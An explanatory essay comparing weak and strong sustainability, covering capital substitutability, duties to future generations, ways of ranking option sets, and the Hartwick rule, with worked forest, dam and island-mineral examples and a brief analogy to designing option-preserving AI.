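# Weak and strong sustainability as precedents for preserving future generations' options

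## What are weak and strong sustainability?

In environmental economics, weak and strong sustainability are rival accounts of what each generation must leave the next. Weak sustainability allows a country to use up forests, fish or oil as long as it builds up other assets of equal value, such as machines or schooling. Strong sustainability requires some parts of nature to survive, however much else the country builds. Economists have argued about this for some fifty years. In the fifth edition of *Weak versus strong sustainability*, Neumayer (2025) still centres the debate on whether other kinds of capital can replace natural capital.

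The word "sustainability" is much older than the debate between its weak and strong forms. Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to the German *Nachhaltigkeit*, and in particular to Hans Carl von Carlowitz's 1713 treatise on forestry. A forester who wants a sustainable yield has one stock to look after, the trees, and can cut roughly what grows back each year. It is harder to judge whether a whole society is sustainable, because it runs some stocks down while building others up.

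### The Brundtland definition

Most modern discussion of sustainability starts from *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a United Nations commission led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. *Our Common Future* defines sustainable development as development that "meets the needs of the present without compromising the ability of future ...". The definition rests on two concepts. The first is needs, above all the essential needs of the world's poor, to which the report gives "overriding priority". The second is the limits that technology and social organisation set on what the environment can provide, now and later. According to the report, new knowledge could increase what a resource base can support, but ultimate limits exist.

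The definition protects an ability but leaves open which things give future people that ability. In the rest of the chapter, the commissioners gave two quite different kinds of advice. They treated minerals and fossil fuels as replaceable. A country may use them, provided they do not run out before acceptable substitutes are ready, and the pace of use should "foreclose as few future options as possible". They also accepted that some forests may shrink in one part of a watershed and spread in another, if planners have allowed for erosion, water and genetic losses. They were much firmer about species. Because extinction is permanent and can narrow the options of later generations, they held that sustainable development requires conservation. At a minimum, they wrote, development must not endanger the atmosphere, the waters, the soils and living beings.

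So readers can quote the same few paragraphs to support either a rule about replacement or a rule about protection. Later writers had to choose between them. The economist Robert Solow, for example, took the duty to be leaving future generations a general capacity to be as well off as people are today.

### Stocks, flows and four kinds of capital

Economists made the definition measurable by restating it in terms of capital. A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, and a flow is an amount that arrives over a period. For example, an orchard is a stock, and the apples it yields each year are a flow. Capital is any stock that can yield a flow of goods or services. *A Framework for the practical application of the concepts of critical natural capital* (Ekins, Simon and colleagues, 2003) sorts capital into four kinds, and a bakery depends on all of them.

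The oven is produced capital, which Ekins and colleagues call manufactured capital. Produced capital is anything people have made that helps production for more than a year, so it excludes the flour, which the baker uses up the same day. The baker's skill is human capital. The firm, with its standing arrangements with the miller and the shops, is social and organisational capital, the networks and organisations through which people combine their work. The soil that grew the wheat is natural capital.

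Natural capital does more than supply raw materials. A forest yields timber, absorbs some of the waste that people produce, helps keep the climate stable and is a pleasant place to walk. Ekins and colleagues regard life-support functions, such as keeping the climate stable, as in many ways the most important, because production would be impossible without them.

The usual test of sustainability rests on the idea that if a stock keeps shrinking, the flow from it must eventually shrink too. In *Capital Substitutability and Weak Sustainability Revisited*, Figge (2005) defines development as sustainable when it leaves the capital stock at least unchanged, so that each generation has at least as much capital as the one before. Ordinary accounts can hide a failure of this test. The United Nations commissioners pointed out that countries measure income from forestry as the value of the timber minus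 the cost of extracting it, and leave out the cost of regrowing the forest unless they actually spend the money. Few people in the debate dispute any of this, but they disagree about whether "the capital stock" means the total or its parts.

### A forest and a school

Suppose a town owns an old forest and has no secondary school. Clearing the forest and selling the timber would raise 10 million euros, enough to build a school. The town's accountants value the standing forest at 8 million, counting all the timber, clean water and recreation they expect it to provide. They value the school at 10 million, based on what its pupils will later earn.

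Weak sustainability is the view that losses of natural capital are acceptable if other capital of equal value replaces them. On this view the town may go ahead, since it ends up 2 million better off. But the sale would fail this test if the town planned to spend the timber money on a festival, or if the accountants had valued the forest at 12 million. Hanley et al. count *Blueprint for a Green Economy* (Pearce et al., 1989) among the first works to explore the idea. Pearce and colleagues defined sustainable development as a state in which the wellbeing of a given population does not decline.

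Strong sustainability is the view that people must maintain some natural capital, whatever happens to other capital. On this view, the surplus of 2 million does not settle the matter, because the town must also ask what the forest does and whether a school could do the same. The trees may hold the soil on the slope above the houses and filter the town's only drinking water. A defender of the weak view may answer that the school's graduates will one day build a filtration plant. The two sides are then arguing about physical facts, such as whether the plant could replace the forest's filtering and whether the slope would hold without trees.

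Herman Daly, an economist on the strong side, argued that produced and natural capital are basically complements rather than substitutes in Daly, Jacobs and Skolimowski's *Discussion of Wilfred Beckerman's article 'Sustainable Development'* (1995), a set of replies to a sceptic. Two things are substitutes if one can do the other's job, and complements if people need both, so that whichever is scarcer limits what they can produce. Daly asked what good a sawmill is without a forest. If he was right, the total of the two kinds of capital would not show whether a shortage of one was limiting production.

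IOSD's *Two Paradigms*, which also uses old-growth forest as its example, notes that a strong view might protect the trees even where development would have increased future generations' opportunities. It loosely links the strong view with an ethics centred on ecosystems and the weak view with one centred on human beings. But Daly's case for natural capital was about future people's capacity to produce, so someone who cares only about human welfare could accept every step of it.

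### Turner's four grades

In 1993, the environmental economist R. Kerry Turner divided the range of positions between "everything is replaceable" and "nothing is replaceable" into four grades. The table gives Ekins and colleagues' description of each grade, and its last column applies each one to the invented town.

| Grade | Can other capital replace nature? | The forest and the school |
|---|---|---|
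| Very weak | Yes, completely | Sell, if the school is worth at least as much |
| Weak | Normally, with exceptions | Sell on the same terms, unless this forest is an exception |
| Strong | Only within serious limits, because some losses are irreversible, the effects are uncertain and some parts of nature contribute in a unique way | Keep whatever in the forest does work that nothing else can do |
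| Very strong | No | Keep the whole forest |

*Comparison of World Views*, a summary table that draws on Turner's work, pairs each grade of sustainability with an outlook, from the "cornucopian" who trusts technology and property rights to the deep ecologist who would severely limit what people take from nature. The table lists the belief that all forms of capital can be converted into one another under the weak grade, but Ekins and colleagues would put it under the very weak one. Such slips are common, and Figge concedes that the literature does not draw a clear line between weak and strong sustainability.

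Hardly anyone defends the bottom row. Ekins and colleagues identify it with what Daly called "absurdly strong sustainability". The label fits, but Daly applied it to the economist Wilfred Beckerman's interpretation of strong sustainability, under which no species may ever die out and no mineral may leave the ground, no matter how many people are starving. Daly agreed that such a rule would be absurd but said that Beckerman had made it up as a straw man. Beckerman also objected to weak sustainability, because he thought that a rule defined by welfare adds nothing to the ordinary aim of maximising welfare. Beckerman (1995) reported in *How Would you Like your 'Sustainability,' Sir?* that his critics Daly and Michael Jacobs shared his objections to the weak version.

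The two middle grades are the serious options. Both allow some replacement, and both admit exceptions. They differ on whether to presume, before seeing the evidence, that replacement works. Ekins and colleagues argue on methodological grounds for the strong presumption, that it does not. An analyst who starts by converting forests and schools into one sum of money can tell whether the sum has fallen, but can't tell from it whether the conversion was legitimate. An analyst who keeps separate records can still add them up later, wherever replacement turns out to work.

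This is sound advice about record-keeping, but it gives the town less guidance on what to do while the pupils wait for their school. That requires a further premise, which Ekins and colleagues supply when they point to irreversibility. People can rebuild a school that burns down, as long as somebody remembers how, but they cannot bring back an extinct species.

### Three choices in every rule

Any sustainability rule, weak or strong, has to specify what people must keep, whether a gain in one thing makes up for a loss in another, and the baseline, which is the state or path against which they measure losses. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these three choices as one.

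Writers have given very different answers about what to preserve for future generations. The Brundtland commissioners named the ability to meet needs, Pearce and colleagues named wellbeing, and Daly named a stock of natural capital. Preserving one of these does not always preserve the others. A generation might inherit every forest its parents had and still be miserable, or inherit a bare hillside and prosper through trade.

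Weak and strong sustainability officially differ over offsetting, but versions of strong sustainability also differ over it. Oezkaynak, Devine and Rigby distinguish a version that protects critical natural capital (roughly, the parts of nature whose functions cannot be performed by produced capital) from one that maintains natural capital in aggregate. They find that neoclassical economists now mostly adopt the aggregate version and measure natural capital by economic value. Under that version, the town could clear its forest and pay for a wetland of equal value somewhere else. There would be a floor for nature as a whole, a minimum that gains elsewhere cannot offset, but not for this particular forest.

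Weak and strong sustainability also differ on what counts as a replacement. According to Figge, weak sustainability requires only that the new asset have the same value as the old one, while strong sustainability requires it to serve the same function. Daly gave the example of oil. He said that money set aside as an oilfield empties should go into new energy supplies or energy efficiency, not law schools. He applied the same rule to any renewable stock that people deliberately run down, so the town's school would not count as a replacement, however good its results were.

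The baseline gets the least attention. If each generation must have as much as the one before, then the standard is whatever the last generation had. Suppose the town's great-grandparents cleared half of the original forest. The town only has to keep the surviving half if the baseline is last year's forest, but it ought to be planting trees if the baseline is the forest of a century ago. Ecologists can tell the townspeople what each forest would do for them, but ecology can't determine which date to use. *A strong sustainability approach to development trajectories* (2022) similarly argues that the "good condition" a society decides to aim for is a social construct, even when scientists supply the measurements.

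### The same choices in the design of AI

Anyone who designs an AI system meant to leave humanity's options open faces these choices too. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend), has written that he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, while acting in ways that "preserve option value". He wanted people, rather than competition, to decide when and how AI takes part in that process. An option-preserving AI has keeping humanity able to choose and change its future as an aim or a constraint. Christiano does not mention capital, so the comparison with sustainability is an inference. Owe and Baum raise the nearest published question, which is whether growing artificial resources, including AI, can offset the loss of natural ones. A designer who shared Christiano's hope would still have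 to say which options count. Suppose the system cures several diseases, and hospitals come to depend on it so heavily that they can't run without it. Patients have gained years of life in which to make choices, but everyone has lost the option of switching the system off without intolerable harm. The designer needs a rule for deciding whether the gain makes up for the loss. The designer also needs a baseline, which could be the world on the day the system started or the world as it would have been if nobody had built it.

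## Do we owe the future a standard of living, a productive capacity or a set of options?

The Brundtland commissioners wanted to protect future generations' ability to meet their needs, an idea older than their report. Gifford Pinchot, the first chief of the United States Forest Service, wrote in 1910 that the living may use all the natural resources they need, provided they do not deprive their descendants of what they will need. Howarth compares the two statements in *Sustainability and the Fair-Sharing Principle* and is struck by how closely they match.

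In a 1997 paper on justice between generations, the political philosopher Brian Barry argued that needs should take priority. His argument, as summarised in the teaching outline *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, starts from the vital interests everyone has, such as staying healthy, raising a family, working and taking part in political life. A person's claim to these does not weaken because she lives far away or will be born in a hundred years. So people today may not satisfy trivial desires in ways that stop later people from meeting their basic needs.

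Few writers on sustainability would reject this minimum, but it offers little guidance once a society is rich enough to meet everyone's needs. Such a society could leave its heirs a much poorer world in which they still had food, housing and medicine. Most of the disagreement is about what the living owe beyond that minimum.

### Solow's capacity to produce wellbeing

In a 1991 lecture, Robert Solow defined the duty to future generations as leaving behind "a generalized capacity to create well-being". He explained his reasoning more fully in *An almost practical step toward sustainability* (Solow, 1992). A generation's standard of living depends on everything that could limit production, including minerals, machines, technical knowledge and skills. People value most natural resources for their uses. Copper wire carries telephone calls, for example, and if glass fibre carries them equally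 well, callers lose nothing when copper runs short. A country can therefore reach the same standard of living with many different mixes of assets. Since the duty is to put that standard of living within reach, Solow concluded that the living owe posterity "whatever it takes" to achieve it, but no particular thing. He thought it neither possible nor desirable to leave the world exactly as people found it.

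This argument rests on a moral premise and on the factual premise that people can replace natural resources on reasonable terms. Solow admitted that he was assuming the factual premise. Without it, he said, the economy would be like a watch that can be wound only once, and there would be no point in talking about sustainability. Even if the premise is true of each resource separately, it may not be true of all of them together. For example, a village with two wells would still have water if it lost one of them, but not if it lost both.

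The moral premise is that the living owe their successors wellbeing and nothing else. Someone could accept everything Solow said about substitution and still reject this premise. Solow himself made exceptions for some irreplaceable things, naming Yosemite and the Lincoln Memorial, which he thought it sensible to preserve for their own sake. He said the calculus of trade-offs does not apply to such things, but he expected them to be rare.

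Solow required only that later generations have the chance to be well off. In 1991 he spoke of leaving them "the option or the capacity" to be as well off as people are now, and in 1992 of "the option of being as well off as its predecessors". If a generation inherits good farmland and lets it wash away, its standard of living falls, but it has no complaint against its grandparents, who left it the capacity to do better. So Solow was already talking about options, and his critics disagree with him about which options count. Solow counted one, the option of reaching a certain level of wellbeing by some route or other.

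### Equal opportunity

Barry also thought that the living owe an opportunity rather than a result, and he derived this from a principle of responsibility. Two people can fairly end up with different amounts if the difference comes from their own choices. But nobody chooses the physical condition of the planet she is born on, so it is unjust to hand on a planet in worse condition. If later people go on a "gigantic spree", in Barry's phrase, and leave the next generation impoverished, the fault is theirs. Barry reasoned in the same way about population. The living must leave enough for as many people as there are now, and if later generations choose to grow, they must bear the consequences. The outline's author finds this a bit strange, because a generation inherits its population size as well.

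Barry argued that the living owe future people opportunity rather than a particular kind of good life, because people should form their own view of what a good life is. He thought it would be presumptuous and unfair to decide this for them and leave whatever that life requires. The living should therefore leave conditions that can support a wide range of views. Yet Barry also held that future people must have mountains that nobody has quarried or covered with ski slopes. This is hard to justify by opportunity alone, because a ski slope opens up one way of life while it closes another, so Barry seems to have relied on a judgement about the good life himself.

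Howarth, an environmental economist, starts from a principle most democracies already accept, that citizens should have equal opportunities to pursue their own idea of a good life. Adults and children alive at the same time are fellow citizens, so adults have no right to enrich themselves at the children's expense, though they have the power to. Every generation overlaps with its children, so each owes the next the same duty. Howarth concludes that future people have a right to life opportunities no smaller than today's, which he calls the Opportunity Principle.

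Howarth then adds a rule about nature, the Fair-Sharing Principle. It holds that present and future people own the environment jointly, so the living may not run down a particular stock unless they compensate those who come later. Like Daly, he would let the living burn oil if they invest in other ways of providing the same energy. But if scientists were confident that the world would warm by 5°C and could not tell what this would do to ecosystems or people, nobody could calculate the compensation. Howarth concludes that the living would then have to prevent the warming.

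Howarth and Solow would probably agree about the oil, but they differ, as the weak and strong views do, over what to presume when the facts are unclear. Howarth presumes that later people are entitled to the asset itself unless they are actually compensated for its loss.

### Freedoms, and owls that nobody needs

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen measures progress by what people are free to do and be. Howarth draws on Sen's *Development as Freedom* (1999), which lists five kinds of freedom: political freedoms, economic facilities, social opportunities, transparency guarantees and protective security. On Howarth's reading, a society should maintain each of these separately, so a rise in income does not make up for losing the right to vote. The list includes almost nothing about nature, and Howarth proposes adding environmental resources.

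Sen's own argument about nature uses the spotted owl. Someone may want the owl to survive even if she never sees one and her standard of living would be the same without it. If the owl dies out, a government that promised her only a standard of living has kept its promise, though she has lost something she had reason to want. Solow could add the owl to his exceptions, next to Yosemite, but if people care about most species in the same way, the exceptions will leave little for his rule to cover.

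According to Howarth, the environmental philosopher Bryan Norton would have the people affected by each decision deliberate about what belongs on the list, because the values they place on nature are often hard to express in any other way. This is reasonable among neighbours, but future people cannot take part.

Edith Brown Weiss, a professor of international law, would instead protect variety in general. *The Planetary Trust* (Weiss, 1984) treats the earth as property held in trust, with each generation as both trustee and beneficiary. Her later principle of options, as the National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) restates it, requires each generation to conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources so as not to "unduly restrict" the options of those who follow. According to *Valuing the Environment*, she holds this view because the living should not try to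 predict what later people will need. A resource may run out before anyone has discovered its best use. She gives the example of natural gas that contains helium, for which developing a substitute later may well cost more than conserving the supply now.

Under Weiss's principle, a generation should not "unduly" restrict the options of later ones. But every generation closes some options and opens others, so applying the principle requires a way to tell which of two inheritances offers more options.

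### Salmon or water-skiing

Suppose a town is deciding whether to dam its river. If it leaves the river alone, its heirs can fish for salmon. If it builds the dam, the salmon will disappear, but its heirs can go boating or water-skiing on the reservoir. If everything else is equal, which choice gives them more freedom?

One method is to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave no alternative to counting, a principle they themselves called naive. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates the axioms:

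- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

In the valley example, the first axiom implies that fishing alone offers as much freedom as boating alone. The third implies that the two remain equal when water-skiing is added to each. The second implies that fishing and water-skiing together offer more freedom than fishing alone. Boating and water-skiing together therefore also offer more freedom than fishing alone, so the reservoir ranks higher. This ranking doesn't depend on how good any of the three activities is.

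The trouble comes from the first axiom. When Foster weakened the other two, the only rankings left were versions of counting that stop at some maximum number of options. He thinks counting is about all people can do if they know nothing about the quality of the options. But they usually know a good deal. The philosopher Danielle Zwarthoed points out that counting treats the choice between brushing one's teeth before or after a shower as equal to the choice of a career or a religion. Her paper *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* also cites Sen's complaint that three terrible options would count for as much as three excellent ones.

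The other obvious method is to judge each set by its best member. If the heirs prefer fishing to boating and boating to water-skiing, the river is the better set, because they prefer fishing to anything the reservoir offers. But this method gives no value to the options they don't choose. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. On this method, she is no freer with many careers open to her than she would be if engineering were the only job she could get. By the same reasoning, the heirs would be no worse off if the town abolished every pastime in the valley except their favourite.

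Foster's own method, which he calls effective freedom, allows for several possible tastes. One set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if, under every preference the chooser might have, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best. Options therefore matter as insurance against uncertainty about tastes. Suppose the heirs may turn out to be anglers, who like fishing best, or boaters, who like boating best, and both groups like water-skiing least. A valley with fishing and boating offers more freedom than one with boating and water-skiing, although each has two activities, because it is better for anglers and equally good for boaters. But the method cannot rank the town's two actual plans.

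| Method | River (fishing) | Reservoir (boating, water-skiing) | Which offers more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 option | 2 options | Reservoir |
| Best member, if the heirs are anglers | Fishing | Boating | River |
| Effective freedom, if they may be anglers or boaters | Better for anglers | Better for boaters | Neither |

The economist Kenneth Arrow closed this gap by giving each possible taste a probability. Suppose anglers would score the river at 10 and the reservoir at 6, while boaters would score the river at 5 and the reservoir at 10. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the heirs will be anglers, the river has an expected score of 8.5 and the reservoir 7.2. If the chance is 30 per cent, the river gets 6.5 and the reservoir 8.8. This method gives the town a complete ranking, but the ranking depends on the town's guess about how likely its heirs are to have each taste.

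### Can anyone measure a capacity without assuming tastes?

Solow warned in 1991 that the tastes of future generations are unknown. His general capacity seems to suit that uncertainty because, like money, it lets heirs choose what they want, but they can choose only from what is still available. If the salmon are gone, heirs who want salmon can't buy them back.

Measuring the capacity raises the same problem. Suppose the reservoir will provide 12 million euros' worth of benefits, and people today value the salmon river it replaces at 8 million. By that valuation, the dam adds 4 million to what the town hands on. If the town's grandchildren would have valued the river at 15 million, the dam leaves them 3 million worse off. The two calculations differ only in how much people want salmon.

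Solow knew that his idea of productive capacity depended on such weights, which economists call shadow prices. Each is supposed to measure what one more unit of an asset adds to present and future wellbeing. Solow said that the right prices would even allow for how each future generation will view its own future. He conceded that market prices cannot do this and that setting the weights takes "a certain amount of guesswork". Environmental assets are even harder to weight because many have no market price to start from. For these, he agreed with the economist Karl-Göran Mäler that governments will have to keep relying on physical indicators.

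Howarth goes further. He thinks it is infeasible to measure trends in later people's welfare when the damage is unpredictable or their preferences are unknown. He adds that welfare is hard to assess even today. In industrialised countries, incomes have grown substantially since the Second World War while reported life satisfaction has risen only slightly, perhaps because people adjust their expectations to what they have.

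Solow's defence was that the guesswork "cannot be avoided by defining the problem away". He was right, and his critics have to guess too. Foster's method needs a list of possible tastes, and Sen's needs a list of freedoms. But listing possible tastes requires less knowledge than estimating a price. The town can be fairly sure that some of its heirs might like fishing without knowing what they would pay for it.

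### Heirs who do not miss the trees

So far the example has assumed that the heirs' tastes are unknown but don't depend on what the town builds. But people who grow up beside a reservoir will probably like boats. If nine in ten heirs become anglers when the town keeps the river, and nine in ten become boaters when it builds the dam, then on the scores above the river gets 9.5 and the reservoir 9.6, because each plan produces people who approve of it. Philosophers call preferences that adjust to what is available "adaptive preferences".

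In 1973 Martin Krieger concluded that there is very little wrong with plastic trees, because society can shape how people experience nature. Barry saw this as a reason to stop measuring sustainability by whether people's wants are satisfied. He imagined people strolling contentedly on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sang, and wrote that "something horrible would have happened to human beings" if they did not miss the real ones.

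Zwarthoed asks what the horror could be, using a version of the example in which nothing else is wrong. Earlier generations have wiped out all plants and animals, but machines now stabilise the soil, absorb carbon and produce protein. People live as comfortably as the Western middle class does today and are just as satisfied. They still have the sky, the sea and the rocks. Zwarthoed doesn't rely on the argument that humans have an inborn love of living things and would always feel the loss, because the evidence she cites gives more support to an inborn fear of nature.

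An appeal to options in general does not help her either. The plastic world lacks trees, but the money that earlier people saved by not conserving them may have paid for new medicines, so its inhabitants may not have fewer options overall. It also does not help to say that a larger set of options is prudent because future tastes are unknown. As Zwarthoed points out, that argument treats those tastes as if they formed independently of what people inherit.

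### Autonomy and the test of variety

Her answer comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that autonomous people partly shape their own lives. To do so, they need certain mental abilities, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz illustrated the last condition with a man trapped for life in a pit, who has enough food but only trivial decisions to make, and a woman on an island with a fierce animal, who can think only about how to avoid being eaten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* similarly describes the risk to future generations as having their options "reduced to an inadequate range".

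For Raz, an adequate range of options must also be varied. It must let people engage in activities that together use all the capacities human beings have an innate drive to exercise: moving about, using the body and the senses, imagining, feeling affection and thinking. This requirement avoids the problem with counting options, because ten kinds of water sport might exercise the same few capacities. It also avoids the problem of adaptive preferences, because a person can be content with a life that leaves some of her capacities unused.

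Zwarthoed admits that a world of plastic trees might pass the test, because people can exercise in gyms, stimulate their senses with computer games and occupy their minds with mathematics. So she strengthens the test. Raz thought that an autonomous person must be free to develop all her capacities to the full, even if she chooses not to. Zwarthoed infers that adequate options must allow full development, and argues that living things may contribute something to it that artefacts cannot.

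The evidence for this is thin, as she largely concedes. In one study, students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing indoors. But designers might be able to reproduce whatever helped them, and the effect may depend on already liking nature, which brings back the original problem. She puts more weight on what people learn in the wild, where it is clearer what they can control and they can deal with things like the weather without being judged. Limited research suggests that direct contact with nature helps children to think and to mature emotionally. But all these studies compare people who see more of nature with people who see less, so they don't show what would happen to people who had none.

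Her remaining argument, which she calls speculative, is that people benefit from encountering complex things that nobody designed. This is plausible to a degree, but the oceans and the weather are also complex, and they survive in her example. She therefore needs the narrower claim that living complexity is special.

Full development is also a very demanding standard. If the living must preserve everything that develops some capacity in a way nothing else can, they may have to preserve every craft, language and musical tradition as well. Zwarthoed herself says it would be unreasonable to ask a generation to keep every past way of life available. She leaves the question of how much of a burden the living should bear to a fuller theory of justice.

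If her argument succeeds, it protects less than Sen or Weiss would want. She allows people to get rid of organisms that threaten them, and she says that a world with only pot plants would be too boring, which suggests that a moderately rich natural world would be enough. Earlier in the paper she imagines heirs who have lost the golden-cheeked warbler, a songbird, and gained a vaccine against a common throat infection. The test of variety does not forbid that exchange. She supports keeping a minimum variety of living things, which would still allow many of Solow's substitutions.

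Zwarthoed also asks whether the living could fell the forests and store the seeds, so that their heirs could plant trees if they wanted them. She doubts that this preserves the same option. A person who has never seen a tree may not want to spend money and effort growing one, so the seeds might never be planted. It is fair to object that growing up among trees also shapes people's tastes and that no inheritance is neutral, but some inheritances are easier to put to another use. Zwarthoed notes that people who inherit a church can turn it into a library. Heirs to a forest can likewise cut it down, while heirs to only the seeds would first have to want a forest and then wait a century or more for it to grow.

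## When does investing the proceeds of a used-up resource protect later generations?

Solow wanted each generation to leave its successors able to live as well as it did, but a country emptying a mine cannot work out from that duty alone how much to save. John Hartwick, an economist at Queen's University in Canada, worked out an amount for an economy that makes one good from capital, labour and a finite stock of minerals. Hartwick (1976) showed that if people use the minerals efficiently and invest exactly what the minerals earn, consumption per person stays constant.

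Economists call this policy the Hartwick rule. It made weak sustainability precise by specifying how much new capital makes up for a lost resource. In the version published in 1977, Hartwick wrote that the policy "implies intergenerational equity". His mathematics was right, but the claim about fairness holds only under conditions he did not spell out.

### An island with one mineral

Hartwick used a model that Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal and Robert Solow had developed in 1974. It has a single good, which people can either consume or add to their capital. Yearly output $Y$ depends on produced capital $K$ and on the amount of the resource used that year, $r$:

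$$Y = K^a r^b$$

One per cent more capital raises output by about $a$ per cent, and one per cent more of the resource raises it by about $b$ per cent. In the model, extraction costs nothing, capital never wears out, and technology and population stay the same. Without any of the resource there is no output, but the more capital people have, the less of the resource they need to produce a given amount. The formula fixes how easily capital can replace the resource, and the results change a good deal under other assumptions.

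Suppose an island has 50 units of capital and a mineral deposit of 62.5 units, with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.2$. If the islanders use 1.25 units of the mineral in the first year, their output is 5.

Resource rent is what a resource earns beyond the cost of extracting it. Extraction is free here, so the rent on one unit is its whole price. In a competitive market, that price equals what the last unit used adds to output, which is $bY/r$, or 0.8 in the first year. The 1.25 units used that year therefore earn a total rent of 1. In this model, total rent is always the share $b$ of output, here one fifth.

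The mineral's price also has to rise at exactly the interest rate, a condition called the Hotelling rule after the economist Harold Hotelling. An owner can sell a unit of mineral today and buy capital, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If the price rises more slowly than the interest rate, she does better to sell now, and if it rises faster, she does better to wait. Owners will sell some and keep some only if the two rates are equal. The interest rate is what an extra unit of capital adds to output, $aY/K$, which is 4 per cent in the first year.

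### Why consumption stays constant

The islanders follow Hartwick's advice by investing the rent of 1 and consuming the other 4. A year later they have 51 units of capital, so they need slightly less of the mineral to produce 5 again.

| Year | Capital | Mineral left | Mineral used per year | Rent per unit | Interest rate | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 62.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 4% | 4 |
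| 50 | 100 | 31.25 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 2% | 4 |
| 150 | 200 | 15.6 | 0.08 | 12.8 | 1% | 4 |

Half the mineral has gone after 50 years, but the islanders never use the last of it. They consume 4 units a year forever.

Consumption is output minus investment, and it stays constant because the two change by the same amount. Here $p$ is the rent per unit of the mineral, $r$ is the amount used each year, $i$ is the interest rate, and a dot marks a yearly rate of change. The islanders invest $pr$. The new capital raises output by $i \cdot pr$, while the change in mineral use alters output by $p\dot{r}$. Investment changes by $\dot{p}r + p\dot{r}$. Under the Hotelling rule, $\dot{p} = ip$, so this equals $i \cdot pr + p\dot{r}$, the same as the change in output.

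If the Hotelling rule holds and people invest the whole rent, consumption stays constant for as long as both remain true. This result doesn't require the formula $K^a r^b$, but whether both conditions can hold forever depends on the formula.

### Why $a$ must exceed $b$

With twice as much capital, the islanders need only a quarter as much mineral per year to produce 5. But they add just 1 unit of capital a year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The first takes 50 years and uses 31.25 units of the mineral. Each later doubling uses half as much mineral as the previous one, so the total never exceeds 62.5 units.

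If $a$ and $b$ are instead both 0.2, doubling the capital only halves the yearly need for the mineral. Each doubling still takes twice as long as the last, so it uses just as much of the mineral, and any finite deposit eventually runs out. If $a$ is smaller than $b$, each doubling uses more than the one before. The islanders can therefore sustain a positive level of consumption forever only if $a$ exceeds $b$, however carefully they invest.

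Even when $a$ exceeds $b$, the size of the deposit limits how much the islanders can consume. With these exponents, producing $Y$ in a given year takes $Y^5/K^2$ units of the mineral. If a fifth of output goes into new capital, the total needed for all future years is $Y^4/(0.2K)$. For an output of 5, the total is 62.5, exactly what the island has. Because the total rises with the fourth power of output, producing 25 per cent more forever takes about 2.4 times as much mineral.

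### Five units instead of four

If the islanders try to consume 5 a year, they can raise output to 6.25 by using 3.81 units of the mineral in the first year. The rent is again a fifth of output, so they invest 1.25 and consume 5. The rent per unit starts at 0.33 and rises at 5 per cent, the same as the interest rate. Each year they satisfy the Hotelling rule, invest the whole rent and consume the same amount as the year before.

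This plan would need 152.6 units of the mineral, but the island has only 62.5. The deposit runs out after about 28 years. The islanders own 85 units of capital, but they cannot produce anything without the mineral. They can consume the capital itself for another 17 years before it runs out too.

Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2002), in *The Hartwick Rule*, used this kind of path to refute the belief that a country must be living sustainably if it invests its resource rents. Net investment, the value of all additions to capital minus the value of all capital used up, is zero in every one of the 28 years. Yet the highest consumption that the islanders could keep up forever falls all the time:

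| Year | Capital | Mineral left | Actual consumption | Highest consumption they could keep up from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 62.5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 62.5 | 32.0 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 75 | 11.6 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 28 | 85 | 0 | 0 from production | 0 |

The accounts don't show the loss because the mineral is priced too low. The first-year price of 0.33 would be correct if the deposit held 152.6 units, so the islanders behave as if they had overestimated their deposit. At the correct price of 0.8, the 3.81 units they use would count as a loss of 3.05, which is 1.8 more than the 1.25 they invest.

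The Hotelling rule does not correct the mistake. In a review of such models, *Why wait?* (2026) states that the rule determines how fast the rent grows, while its level depends on the stock. A price that starts far too low can still rise at the right rate for decades. According to *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth* (2013), Solow warned in 1974 that several patterns of extraction can obey the rule in the short term and still be wrong in the long term, so market participants need a reasonably accurate view of the distant future.

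### Correct prices for a bad future

Better foresight might prevent this. On the day the deposit runs out, the islanders would pay a lot for a little more of the mineral. An owner who saw that day coming would hold some back, which would raise the price today. The path that ends after 28 years is therefore inefficient, meaning the islanders could have more at one time without having less at another.

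Asheim and colleagues answered with a second example, in which nobody makes a mistake. In the island's terms, the deposit now holds only about 31.5 units, enough for the islanders to consume about 3.4 a year forever. For 50 years they consume 4 a year and invest the annual rent of 1, as in the sustainable plan for the larger deposit. Their descendants then start consuming at a rate of 105 a year and, in less than a year, use up all 100 units of capital and the last of the mineral, leaving nothing for later generations.

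Everybody foresees this, and the price of the mineral rises at the interest rate until the end. The path is efficient, since nobody could have more unless somebody else had less. For 50 years, net investment is zero at correct prices, yet the island consumes more than it could sustain.

The mineral's first-year price in this example is 0.8. If the islanders had planned to consume 3.4 forever, the price would have been about 1.6, even with the same capital and deposit. Both prices are correct, each for a different future, because the mineral is worth less if nobody will be alive to use it after year 51.

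A serious problem with judging sustainability from today's prices is that a stock's shadow price depends on what later people will do with it. Asheim and colleagues point out that the more that distant generations will consume, the higher the relative price of natural capital is today. To calculate whether people today are providing for later generations, an accountant would therefore need to know how well those generations will live.

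Even positive net investment does not prove that an economy's consumption is sustainable. In 1994 Geir Asheim and John Pezzey independently described economies that maximise a weighted sum of all generations' wellbeing, with less weight on later generations. In its early years, such an economy can build up more capital than it uses up while already consuming more than it can sustain.

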